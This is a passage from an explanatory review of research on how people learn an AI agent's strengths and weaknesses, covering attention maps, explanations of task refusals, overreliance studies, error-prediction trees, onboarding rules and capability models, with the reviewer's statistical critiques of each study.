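Alipour and colleagues tested directly whether explanations of single answers teach people an agent's strengths and weaknesses. In their ranking experiment, described in the first section, people ranked four types of question by how well an agent answered them. The two agents were typical of their time and chose each answer from a fixed list of about 3,000, which made them far more limited than today's models that handle text and images. The weaker agent, SVQA, followed a 2017 design. The stronger one, SOBERT, also used features of the objects in the picture and an early language model called BERT. The agents' attention maps showed which parts of the picture had the most weight in producing the answer. SVQA's maps were often scattered, while SOBERT's covered broader areas around whole objects.

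For each agent, ten people worked without maps and ten with them. Each person went through 25 blocks of four questions, one of each type, and saw the agent's five most probable answers, their probabilities and a measure of confidence. The groups with maps saw the map before the answers.

| | SVQA, no maps | SVQA, maps | SOBERT, no maps | SOBERT, maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final correlation with the true ranking | 0.757 | 0.805 | 0.611 | 0.921 |
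| Fastest learning (rise in correlation per block) | 0.0105 | 0.0769 | 0.0253 | 0.0468 |

The learning rates come from a curve that Alipour and colleagues fitted to each group's correlations:

$$c = \alpha e^{-\beta b} + \delta$$

Here $c$ is the correlation after $b$ blocks, $\delta$ is the level it approaches and $\beta$ sets how fast it gets there. For people who improve, $\alpha$ is negative, and the curve is steepest at the start. With maps, $\delta$ was 0.808 for SVQA and 1.0 for SOBERT. Calculated from the published figures, the remaining gap to $\delta$ halved roughly every three or four blocks for SVQA and every eight or nine for SOBERT. People with SVQA's maps learned quickly and then stopped improving, while people with SOBERT's maps learned more slowly but went further. The limit of 1.0 doesn't show that they would eventually have ranked the types perfectly, because Alipour and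 colleagues capped $\delta$ at 1 and the fit reached that cap.

People also rated how helpful each map was before they saw the answers. They rated 17% of SVQA's maps unhelpful on counting questions, its weakest type, and 8% on questions about actions, its strongest. For SOBERT the figures were 7% and 3%. People found both agents' maps unhelpful about twice as often on the agent's weakest type as on its strongest, and this kind of clue could carry over to new questions.

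The groups were very small, though. Maps raised the final correlation for SVQA by 0.048 (p = 0.07), a third of the difference between the two groups that saw no maps. For SOBERT the increase was 0.31 (reported p = 3.7 × 10⁻⁸). With ten people in each group, a p-value that small would require the group averages to differ by about four standard deviations, so the test probably treated repeated rankings by the same people as independent. Some of SOBERT's gain also comes from the unusually low score of its comparison group.

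A correlation over four items is a coarse measure. If it is Spearman's, swapping two neighbouring types lowers it from 1 to 0.8, so both SVQA groups were about one such swap from the true order. SOBERT's 0.921 is roughly what a group would average if 60% of its rankings were perfect and the rest had one such swap.

A more serious problem is that people may have ranked the types by general beliefs about which questions are hard. Both agents did best on actions, then attributes, objects and counting, so anyone who assumed that order from the start would have scored perfectly with either agent without seeing any answers. The scoring even favours such a person, because it compares each ranking with the agent's overall accuracy, while people gave the ranking after a block of only four questions. If SOBERT was as accurate on these questions as it usually is, it got all four right in about a third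 of the blocks, which left no errors to rank by. In other blocks it may have got a counting question right and an action question wrong, and someone who ranked the types by what they saw would have lost points.

People in every group could hold these beliefs, so the beliefs alone don't explain why the groups with maps did better. But a map spread over a crowd of small objects might remind someone that counting is hard without teaching them anything about the agent. Testing the maps on an agent that counts well and recognises actions badly would help show whether the maps teach people about the agent or only remind them of what they already believe.

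### Explaining why an agent refuses a task

In a team, an agent can also explain why it proposes to hand over a task or refuses to take one on. If it refuses without explaining, its teammates can't tell whether it lacks the skill or is busy. Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*, studied these exchanges in two simulated tasks, repairing a damaged naval ship and rescuing people from collapsed buildings.

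They first tested teams of only artificial agents on the ship task. Agents that knew each other's skills perfectly and used this knowledge to exchange tasks finished 46% faster in an easy scenario and 43% faster in a difficult one than agents that kept their assigned tasks.

In the main experiment, people worked with two agents that had different skills. On the ship, for example, one agent was good at repairing sensors and weapons and the other at repairing the mobility systems. An agent refused a request if the team member asking was better at the job, or if the agent was too far away or too busy. Schadd and colleagues analysed data from 36 people. Each person did one task with agents that explained their requests and replies, and the other task with agents that didn't.

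Explanations helped people predict when an agent would make, accept or refuse a request. People scored 0.74 on average with explanations and 0.59 without, where 1 is a perfect score (p = 0.030). With explanations, they also gave more valid reasons for the agents' behaviour (7.67 per person, compared with 4.67) and mentioned workload about twice as often. But they were not significantly better at choosing the best agent for a task (p = 0.22) or the best task for an agent (p = 0.82).

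Schadd and colleagues conclude that explanations gave people more accurate mental models. People's answers did improve on questions about the agents' behaviour, but not on questions about their competence. People could watch the agents work throughout, so they may have learned most of what they needed to know about the agents' skills by watching. Workload is harder to see, and the explanations apparently did more to make people aware of it.

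They also conclude that explanations didn't improve team performance, but they report people's ratings, not how quickly the teams finished, so whether the teams did better remains open. Ratings of how smoothly the team worked together didn't differ. Mental effort averaged 11.0 out of 20 with explanations and 11.6 without. They describe this difference as not significant, but their table of results gives p = 0.012.

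### Explanations that persuade whether or not the agent is right

Several earlier studies found that explanations made people working with an AI more accurate. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in these studies was more accurate alone than when working with people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. When the AI alone is more accurate than the team, anything that makes people accept more of its answers will raise the team's accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when the AI is wrong.

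To see this, let $a$ be the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when the two disagree, regardless of which is right. Their joint accuracy is

$$P(\text{both right}) + a\,P(\text{only AI right}) + (1-a)\,P(\text{only person right}).$$

Raising $a$ changes this accuracy by the increase in $a$ times the difference between the AI's accuracy and the person's. In the hotel study, a ten-point rise in $a$ would add 3.6 percentage points. If the AI and the person are equally accurate, raising $a$ adds nothing.

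Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, some also supported its second choice, and an adaptive version included the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low. About 100 people in each condition completed the task. They learned after each case whether they had been right. Those judging reviews earned 5 cents for every correct decision and a bonus if they were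 right more than 90% of the time, which they couldn't achieve by simply following the AI.

On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the answer. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. Bansal and colleagues found that explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and the LSAT when it was wrong. Overall, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

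On book reviews, by contrast, people were 5% more accurate with explanations than with confidence alone when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw these mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Afterwards, 30% of the people judging book reviews commented that they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering LSAT questions.

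Explanations added so little partly because the AI's confidence already indicated where most of its errors were. In both sets of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors fell in the half where its confidence was lower. Knowing only which half a review was in predicts the AI's errors with an AUC of 0.72. Someone who accepted every answer in the confident half and judged the rest alone, at the usual 82% accuracy, would be right 89% of the time, assuming the reviews the AI finds hard are no harder for people. People shown confidence scores also reached 89% on beer reviews.

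The explanations also gave people few ways to recognise a wrong answer. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote an argument for every wrong option, as concise as the arguments for the right ones and in the same tone. This makes the LSAT task a severe but not unrealistic test, since language models can also write plausible arguments for wrong answers. Better explanations of this kind mostly made people more satisfied with the AI's help. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the adaptive version with highlights chosen by a researcher rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but they were no more accurate.

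People may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the agent is competent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments that suggest the presence of an explanation increases trust. If an agent explains every answer, people can't use the presence of an explanation to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so it can only raise their trust in all of them.

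A more recent experiment fits this idea but is too small to be strong evidence. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) had 15 people review loan applications with two AI systems, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with explanations that people could query. People were also more accepting of the less accurate system when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning. Each type of explanation had only about four participants, and the ones that people could query also contained more information. A cleaner test would include an explanation that looks like the others but contains no useful information.

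### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues think that overreliance is often a choice. Checking an AI takes effort, and people have little reason to check an explanation if that takes as much effort as doing the task. On this account, explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier studies because they didn't make checking easy enough.

A simple version of the trade-off shows where a competence model comes in. Suppose the person thinks the AI is right with probability $p$ on some kind of case. Let $k$ be the effort of checking its answer, and $g$ the value of correcting a wrong answer, less the effort of working out the right one. Checking is worthwhile when

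$$k < (1-p)\,g.$$

For the example agent, a check is worth at most $g/20$ on type A and at most $g/2$ on type B. A good competence model therefore helps people decide where to check, and someone who believes the agent is 95% reliable everywhere will skip the type B checks, which matter most. An explanation can help by lowering $k$, even if it doesn't change $p$.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 online workers. People had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it recommended, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

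The highlighted path made no clear difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 cells), it reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues appear to report this result in log-odds, in which case the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times higher without the path. They had also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes, but the estimate there was too uncertain to support one.

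Explanations reduced overreliance only when the path was easy to check. People overrelied more when the path was described in words ("left, up, right, up") than when it was highlighted, and no less than when they got no explanation. This also counts against the idea that any explanation raises trust, since the written paths would then have increased overreliance. When the highlighting changed colour where the path crossed a wall, people never accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. In another study, people relied on wrong answers less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or came with harder mazes.

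Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. Mazes are an exception, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer right. A highlighted sentence in a beer review is much weaker evidence, because the reviewer may change their mind in the next paragraph. Comments collected by Bansal and colleagues are consistent with this argument. Among people who mentioned using the explanations, 17% of those judging reviews said they had used them to validate the AI's answers, compared with 2% of those answering LSAT questions, where checking an argument takes more work.

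The maze studies also provide little evidence about whether checking improves people's competence models. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the AI's errors evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that people wouldn't notice a pattern, and they gave no feedback in the main phase. People caught errors one at a time but had no pattern from which to learn where the next one would be.

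### What each route requires

An explanation can expose a bad reason only if it shows the reason the agent actually used. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the original. The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that such an imitation is either unfaithful to the original or of unknown faithfulness, since a complete and faithful one would make the original understandable on its own. The person must also know enough to recognise that the reason is bad. The medical experts who noticed the asthma problem were looking at a model whose workings people can read directly, and they knew that asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia.

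A person can check an answer even if the explanation isn't faithful to how the AI reached it. A path out of a maze, for example, is correct however the AI found it. This is a good reason to prefer checkable explanations where a task allows them. Afroogh and colleagues go further and argue that experts should test AI outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of trying to explain them afterwards. But a check has to be easy and has to settle whether the answer is right, and it improves a competence model only if the agent's errors follow some pattern and the person keeps track of the results.

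For a pattern to carry over, the explanations have to differ visibly between the cases the agent handles well and those it handles badly. The difference can be as simple as a confidence figure. Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, had 73 students at a US military school search buildings with virtual robots that judged whether each was safe. The robots were wrong about three of the 15 buildings in every mission, and half of the robots stated their confidence. In the second mission, their stated confidence was 63% for the three buildings they got wrong and at least 86% for the rest. Eight of 68 people ignored the robot on exactly those three buildings, and by the fifth mission, 18 of 63 people made the right choice on every building. Those totals include people whose robot gave no confidence figure, so the share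 was probably higher among those who saw one.

A rule such as "ignore it below 80%" works only as long as a given confidence figure continues to correspond to the same accuracy. Pynadath and colleagues gave every robot a faulty camera that couldn't detect gunmen, while its sensor for chemical and other weapons worked perfectly. Someone who knew this could trust the robot in a town where the only danger was chemical and distrust it where there were gunmen, even if it didn't state its confidence.

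## Learning a competence model from an agent's record of successes and errors

People who worked with the faulty-camera robots could learn about the fault only from the 15 buildings they searched in each mission. A program could look for a pattern in the logs of every mission. If the logs recorded the danger in each building, the program would soon find that the errors happened in buildings with gunmen. People could then read that finding before they worked with a robot.

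### Turning a record into a map of errors

The method starts from past cases with known correct answers. For each case $i$, with features $x_i$ and correct answer $y_i$, it replaces the answer with a label for whether the agent $h$ was right:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h(x_i) = y_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A second model then learns to predict $z$ from $x$, so it approximates the agent's error boundary. Almost any classifier could do this, but people have to be able to read the result. A decision tree works well because it sorts cases into groups, called leaves, by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the answers describe each group. The person sees these descriptions and the agent's success rate in each group.

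A tree might split 900 past cases from the example agent into 600 of type A, with 30 errors, and 300 of type B, with 150 errors. The success rates, 95% and 50%, are more useful than labeling each group "right" or "wrong". If the agent were right on 55% of type B, the tree would label both types "right", and a person who is right 70% of the time would see no reason to override the agent on either.

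### A tree that predicts a forest's errors

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an agent that predicts whether someone earns more than 80,000 dollars a year. The agent was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on 70% of a dataset of 196,665 people in California in 2018, and it correctly classified 80% of the rest.

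They then trained a single tree on the same 70% to predict whether the forest had been right. The forest was right on 90% of these cases, so a tree that always predicted "right" would have scored 90% without identifying any errors. To prevent this, they balanced the data so that half the cases were errors. The tree had 517 nodes and was up to ten questions deep. It predicted whether the forest was right with 66% accuracy, presumably on balanced data, where guessing gives 50%.

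Balancing makes the agent look worse than it is. If a share $q$ of a leaf's balanced cases are right answers, and the agent is right on a share $\pi$ of all cases, its actual accuracy in that leaf is

$$\frac{q\pi}{q\pi + (1-q)(1-\pi)}.$$

With $\pi = 0.8$, the agent's actual accuracy in an evenly split leaf is 80%. The agent is wrong more often than right only where $q$ is below 0.2. When such a tree labels a leaf "wrong", it therefore means only that the agent is less reliable there than usual.

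Even a tree this weak could be useful. Suppose it is 66% accurate on both the forest's right predictions and its wrong ones. It would flag about 40% of new cases, and the forest would be right on 67% of the flagged cases and 89% of the rest. People in the study that followed were right 78% of the time without help. If they were equally accurate on flagged and unflagged cases, they could be right 84% of the time by deciding the flagged cases themselves and accepting the forest's answer on the rest.

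The tree would probably have been better if it had been trained on the forest's errors in the unused 30% of the data. A forest fits the cases it was trained on more closely than new ones, which is why its accuracy fell from 90% to 80%. The tree was trained only on the errors that remained after this close fit, so its training data included none of the errors the forest makes on new people. The unused 30% contained about 11,800 such errors, not many fewer than the roughly 13,800 errors in the training data.

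### Did the tree help people?

Behzad and colleagues tested the tree with 272 people in the US, who judged incomes from a table of attributes such as age, education and weekly working hours. After 10 practice cases, each person judged 40 more for a bonus and learned after each one whether they were right. The forest was wrong on 8 of the 40. People saw only the leaf's success rate, presented as the AI's accuracy for similar individuals, next to its overall accuracy of 80%. The researchers had considered showing the tree, or the path a case took through it, but decided that this would overwhelm people.

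| What people saw | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.780 |
| The AI's prediction only | 0.790 |
| The prediction, after being told that the AI is 80% accurate | 0.796 |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence | 0.825 |
| The prediction and its accuracy for similar individuals | 0.815 |

Someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 0.800. People who saw the confidence or the tree's figure did significantly better than people with no AI, by 1.8 and 1.4 cases out of 40, but the researchers collected the no-AI group's data separately and didn't assign people to that group at random. People who saw the tree's figure scored 0.025 higher than people who saw only the prediction, a difference of about one and a half standard errors that could easily be chance.

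Behzad and colleagues conclude that the tree's figure helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than confidence did. But the difference between the two groups was not significant, and the group with the tree's figure scored slightly lower on average.

People tended to follow the AI's wrong predictions more often when the figure they saw was high and less often when it was low. The researchers chose the forest's errors so that both figures were appropriately below 80% in half of them and misleadingly high in the other half. When the figures were low, the odds of following a wrong prediction were 39% lower with confidence and 45% lower with the tree's figure than with the prediction alone. When the figures were high, the odds were 2.8 times as high with confidence and 1.9 times as high with the tree's figure. Across all the wrong predictions, neither figure significantly changed how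 often people followed the AI. Their scores improved because they accepted more of its correct predictions.

The main reason to build a separate error model is that it might warn people when the agent is confidently wrong. This study couldn't detect that advantage, because the researchers selected cases where the tree's figure and the agent's confidence fell on the same side of 80%. Participants also never saw which individuals counted as similar, so the figure gave them little they could apply to a new case. Their ratings of how well they understood the AI didn't differ significantly between groups.

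### Finding where a person should change their habits

Whether a person should use an agent in a region of cases depends on the person's accuracy there as well as the agent's, and a rule doesn't help people who already follow it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, an algorithm that takes both points into account. It finds regions of cases and gives each a rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore it".

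IntegrAI needs a fuller record than the error tree does. For each case, the record contains the correct answer, the agent's answer, the answer a person gave alone, and whether a person working with the agent relied on it. The agent must not have trained on these cases, because its accuracy on them would overstate its accuracy on new ones. The best decision on a case is to rely on the agent if its answer was better than the person's, and otherwise to ignore the agent.

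The value of a rule is how much it improves on people's existing habits. Let $\ell_i(r_0)$ be the loss on case $i$ if the person follows their habit, and $\ell_i(r)$ the loss if they follow the rule. The gain in a region $N$ is

$$G(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \left[\ell_i(r_0) - \ell_i(r)\right].$$

If every wrong answer counts as 1, this is the number of errors the rule prevents. In a region of 100 images where the agent gets 90 right and people on their own get 70 right, telling people to use the agent prevents 20 errors if they have been ignoring it, and none if they have always used it.

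To find regions, IntegrAI turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. For images it uses CLIP, a model that puts pictures and text in the same space, so that a cluster of pictures is likely to have something in common that words can describe. A case belongs to a region if

$$\lVert w \circ ((e_i, a_i) - c) \rVert < \gamma,$$

where $e_i$ is its embedding, $a_i$ is the agent's output, $c$ is the region's centre and $\gamma$ its radius. The weights $w$, which multiply the differences one by one, let some dimensions count more than others. Because $a_i$ is included, a region can depend on what the agent answered as well as on the picture.

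Each region must contain between a minimum and a maximum share of the cases. A set share of its cases must have the same best decision, and its rule must produce a minimum gain. In one test, a region had to cover between 1% and 20% of the data, and 80% of its cases had to have the same best decision. The algorithm adds regions one at a time and calculates each new gain as if people already followed the earlier rules. Where regions overlap, people follow the majority of the rules, and outside all regions they decide as they usually do.

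Mozannar and colleagues first tested the regions without new participants. On road images that IntegrAI hadn't seen, a simulated person who followed the rules from ten of its regions erred on 17.8% of them, compared with about 19% using regions from three other methods. On three other datasets, at least one of the other methods did about as well as IntegrAI.

Another test measured how well IntegrAI recovered strengths and weaknesses planted in simulated agents and people. The measure was the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. IntegrAI scored 0.02 on road images, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.17 on exam questions. Its rules can therefore reduce errors without giving a person an accurate picture of where the agent fails.

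### Putting a region into words

A person can't apply a rule about a cluster of embeddings, so each region needs a description. In an earlier study by Mozannar and others, people wrote their own descriptions, and only about half got them right. IntegrAI uses a language model to write the descriptions. The model receives captions of 15 cases inside the region and 5 outside it, and writes a short description that distinguishes the two groups.

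To find mistakes in the description, the algorithm places it in the same space as the cases. It finds the case outside the region that most resembles the description and the case inside the region that least resembles it. It then adds both to the lists and prompts the language model to write a new description.

One region contained images of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the darkness and the weather but not the absence of cars, because captions usually mention only what is in a picture. The search for counterexamples then found an image of a city street full of cars at night, which was outside the region but resembled the description. After another round, the description specified an uncongested highway.

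This correction makes sense, but its measured benefit was small. In a test on groups of photographs that shared one object, the language model described a group of apple pictures as "fruit" when it saw only cases from inside the group. With outside cases and five rounds of correction, it wrote "apple". Across all groups, the average similarity to the correct word rose only from 65.1 to 67.0 with outside cases and to 68.0 after ten rounds, with standard errors of about 3.

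### Two tests of the rules

Mozannar and colleagues then gave people the rules in two ways. In onboarding, people tried an example from each region, saw whether they and the AI were right, and then read the region's description and rule. With live recommendations, whenever a new case fell into a region, that region's rule appeared next to the AI's answer. Everyone, including people who got neither, first saw a card with facts about the AI, such as its average accuracy.

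One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred road images, with 20 images per person in each condition. The other was to answer multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a now outdated language model, which also explained each answer in one sentence.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
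| With the AI and onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With the AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With the AI, onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Onboarding raised people's accuracy with the AI on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests), though the paper's introduction gives the gain as 5.2%. People also clicked to use the AI's answer on 25.5% of images after onboarding, versus 16.5% without it.

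It is less clear whether IntegrAI's regions caused the gain. A simpler version of the onboarding used regions from another method and gave no descriptions. People who received it scored 80.4%, not significantly better than those who had no onboarding. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that practice alone doesn't explain the gain. But the gap between the two versions is only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 calculated from their figures. The versions also differed in regions and descriptions, so even a clear gap wouldn't show which mattered.

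When people received recommendations as well as onboarding, they used the AI's answer on 66.5% of images, and their accuracy fell back to about that of the AI alone.

Onboarding made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people could already tell when to doubt GPT-3.5 from its explanations, some of which included a statement that the question couldn't be answered from the information given. They also point to the AI's 20-point lead over people. With a lead that large, ignoring the AI helps only where it does far worse than usual or the person does far better, which leaves few useful rules to teach.

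People given recommendations without onboarding scored 5.2 points lower on exam questions and took about six seconds longer per question. The paper describes this as a negative effect, but the corrected p-value is 0.101, so the evidence for harm is weak. The results also provide no evidence that people can skip onboarding and simply follow the recommendations as they appear.

### Learning what an agent can achieve

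Labels of "right" and "wrong" fit agents that give one answer per case. But a robot may take dozens of actions to finish a job, and its user mostly wants to know which results it can achieve from which starting points. In *Capability Models and Their Applications in Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati define a capability as the ability to reach an end state $s_E$ from a starting state $s_I$. They write it as $s_I \Rightarrow s_E$ and assign it the probability that the agent has some plan for getting from $s_I$ to $s_E$.

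The start and end states can both be partial. "Has coffee beans ⇒ has coffee" omits the water the agent may need and the state of the kitchen afterwards. It also doesn't specify how the agent makes the coffee. This makes a capability easier to learn than a full model of the agent's actions, because an observer who misses most of the steps can still record the start and end states.

Their main example is a human courier, since they wanted robots to be able to model human partners, but the same calculation works for a machine. A manager may see only which packages arrive. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts affect the probability of which others, and it contains each fact twice, once for the start and once for the end. For each combination of relevant facts, it keeps two counts, $a$ for successes and $b$ for failures. After $s$ more successes and $t$ more failures, the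 estimated probability of success is

$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+s+t}.$$

Suppose both counts start at 1, so that the first estimate is 50%. If the courier then delivers 8 of 10 packages with a trolley and 3 of 10 without one, the estimates become 75% and 33%. The manager could reasonably send a robot to fetch the courier a trolley.

Zhang and colleagues report only a preliminary test, in a simulated world of three blocks. They generated plans for 20 problems, deleted between one and five actions from each to imitate an incomplete record, and showed that the resulting model could produce a sensible plan for rearranging the blocks. They didn't measure how accurate its probabilities were.

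A competence model learned from such a record can also be wrong about what causes failures. If the courier takes a trolley only for heavy packages, deliveries with a trolley may fail more often than deliveries without one, and the model could wrongly predict that using a trolley makes failure more likely. Recording weight would fix this error, but an observer can't record everything that affects a courier's choices. To separate the effect of the trolley from the courier's reasons for taking it, someone has to give the courier a trolley for a light package and observe the result.

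### Asking the agent instead of watching it

In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) run such tests automatically in a simulator. Their example is a game like *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the hero Link must defeat a monster called Ganon, collect a key and leave through a door. The agent's actions are keystrokes. Knowing them is little help in judging what the agent can achieve, because two agents with the same keys can have very different capabilities if one plans better.

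The algorithm doesn't require knowledge of how the agent plans. It starts with a vocabulary of facts that a user would understand, such as "Ganon is alive" or "Link is next to the door", each with a test for whether it is true in the game. It then gives the agent random tasks and translates what happens into this vocabulary. Many keystrokes change none of these facts, so the algorithm drops them. Each remaining change, such as Ganon going from alive to defeated, becomes a candidate capability. The algorithm also replaces particular objects and positions with variables, so one description covers the same event anywhere on the map.

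The candidates are incomplete at this stage. Link may have had the key every time he defeated Ganon, but that doesn't prove that he needs it. The algorithm considers whether each fact must be true beforehand, must be false, or makes no difference. It picks two of these possibilities and constructs a situation in which they would lead to different results. It then has the agent try to get from one state to another and discards a possibility that the result contradicts. For example, if the agent starts with Ganon alive and reaches a state that is the same except that Ganon is gone, the algorithm rules out the possibility that Ganon must already be dead for Link to defeat him. It tests the effects of each capability in the same way.

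Verma and colleagues prove that the resulting descriptions agree with the observed behaviour and that the agent can carry out every capability they describe. With unlimited observations, the algorithm will also find every capability that the vocabulary can express. The proofs assume that actions have no random effects, that nothing in the game is hidden and that the vocabulary is adequate to describe the capabilities. They also assume that the agent can move between any two states that look the same in the user's vocabulary. For example, Link has to face Ganon to defeat him, and the vocabulary has no word for the direction Link faces, but this doesn't matter as long as Link can turn round.

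Half of 84 online workers read descriptions of six discovered capabilities, and the other half read descriptions of the keystrokes. Both groups then saw pairs of images and chose the sequence that would take the agent from one to the other. The group that read about capabilities was significantly faster on all five questions and gave more correct answers. This isn't surprising, since "defeat Ganon" is much shorter than the list of keystrokes needed to do it. The questions didn't test whether people could recognise a task that the agent would fail.

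Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, extended the approach to actions with several possible outcomes. Their algorithm is given the names of the agent's capabilities and learns what each one requires and what it does. In each query, the agent follows a policy several times from the same state. The algorithm first learns which outcomes are possible, then estimates their probabilities from how often they occurred.

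The example is a café robot told to pick up an item. It must have an empty gripper and a charged battery, and it must be where the item is. When these conditions hold, it ends up holding the item 70% of the time, loses its charge 20% of the time and changes nothing 10% of the time. The robot can try again if nothing changes, so a user can work out that its chance of eventually getting the item is 0.7/0.9, or about 78%. Its chance of clearing three items before it loses its charge is only 47%, even if it never fails at anything else.

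### Few errors, missing features and changed conditions

A good agent makes few errors to learn from. If it is right 95% of the time, 1,000 cases contain about 50 errors, and ten regions of 100 cases contain about five each. Even if the agent were equally reliable in all ten, the worst region would typically show eight or nine errors by chance, and a program that looks for unreliable regions would probably report it. Testing the regions on fresh cases would expose the mistake but would require still more errors. Queries can produce more data on demand, but each estimate needs many runs. If the café robot succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 85%.

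All these methods also depend on which features are available. An error tree can split cases only by what someone recorded. Zhang and colleagues mention an agent who has a driving licence but can't drive a manual car. If the model doesn't include that fact, it can only average over trips in manual and automatic cars. A similar problem would arise if Verma and colleagues' game agent sometimes had no sword and the vocabulary had no word for one.

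IntegrAI partly avoids this, because embeddings can capture features that nobody has named. But the person still has to recognise the region from its description or trust a live recommendation, and recommendations didn't reliably help in the two studies. A very precise region may also need a description too long to remember, like that of a decision-tree leaf ten questions deep, so parsimony matters here as much as it does when people learn from experience.

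Even a correct competence model goes out of date. As wages rise, more people earn over $80,000, and both the forest that predicts income and the tree that predicts the forest's errors become less accurate. IntegrAI also depends on how much people relied on the agent when the record was made, so a rule that corrected their reliance then may add nothing once that reliance has changed.

A long record can make the problem worse. Suppose the courier model has counted 800 successes and 200 failures, and then the job changes so that every delivery fails. It takes another 600 failures to bring the estimate down to 50%. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving older experience less weight or occasionally dividing both counts by a constant. Dividing them by 100 when the job changes would reduce the 600 failures needed to six, but the estimate would also fluctuate more while conditions stayed the same. With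 a simulator that still matches the real conditions, repeating the queries after every update avoids this trade-off, because nobody has to wait for the agent to fail in use.

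## Agents that assess and report their own competence

An agent with a simulator of its task can also test itself before it starts. It runs the task many times in simulation, compares the results with the user's requirements, and reports how well it is likely to do. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "proficiency self-assessment" for a robot's ability to judge its own performance on a particular task under particular conditions.

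A confidence score for a single answer covers much less than an assessment of competence at a whole task. Suppose a robot has a 99% chance of getting each move right, mistakes are independent, and one wrong move ruins the job. If a job takes 100 moves, the robot will finish only about 37% of its jobs. A score for one move also leaves out the standard of success for the job. A robot that nearly always delivers within an hour may hardly ever deliver within 20 minutes. The difference between one step and the whole job also matters when language models predict whether they will complete a long task.

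Unlike a record of past errors, simulation can also cover a map where the agent has never driven. But the person still has to understand the result. Norton and colleagues describe a cycle in which the robot assesses itself and communicates its proficiency, the person forms an understanding of it, and the robot interprets the person's intentions. So even an accurate assessment can do harm if its wording misleads the person.

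### What DARPA asked for

In DARPA's view, learning systems could perform well in conditions like those they were trained in, but they couldn't describe their strategies, how completely they had been trained for a given task, what influenced their actions or how likely they were to succeed. Its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme aimed to give human operators this information so that they could plan missions and decide how much autonomy to allow.

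The programme also asked its contractors for ways to check the assessments. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, list four criteria. Coverage is whether the assessment includes everything that influences competence, and correctness is whether it gets the effect of each influence right. Fidelity is whether it predicts the level of competence accurately, and reliability is whether the agent then keeps to that level.

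DARPA's description of the completed programme gives no results, so the evidence comes from the contractors. One contractor, the US research company Charles River Analytics, ran a project called ALPACA. The company's *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes an agent that learned to move through a simple grid world on normal and slippery floors. It took the shortest path on normal floors and kept well away from obstacles on slippery ones. The researchers recovered these two strategies from the agent's observed paths alone, which fell into separate clusters. They planned to use causal models to turn such findings into statements for people, and to move from the grid to a more realistic simulator and then a real robot.

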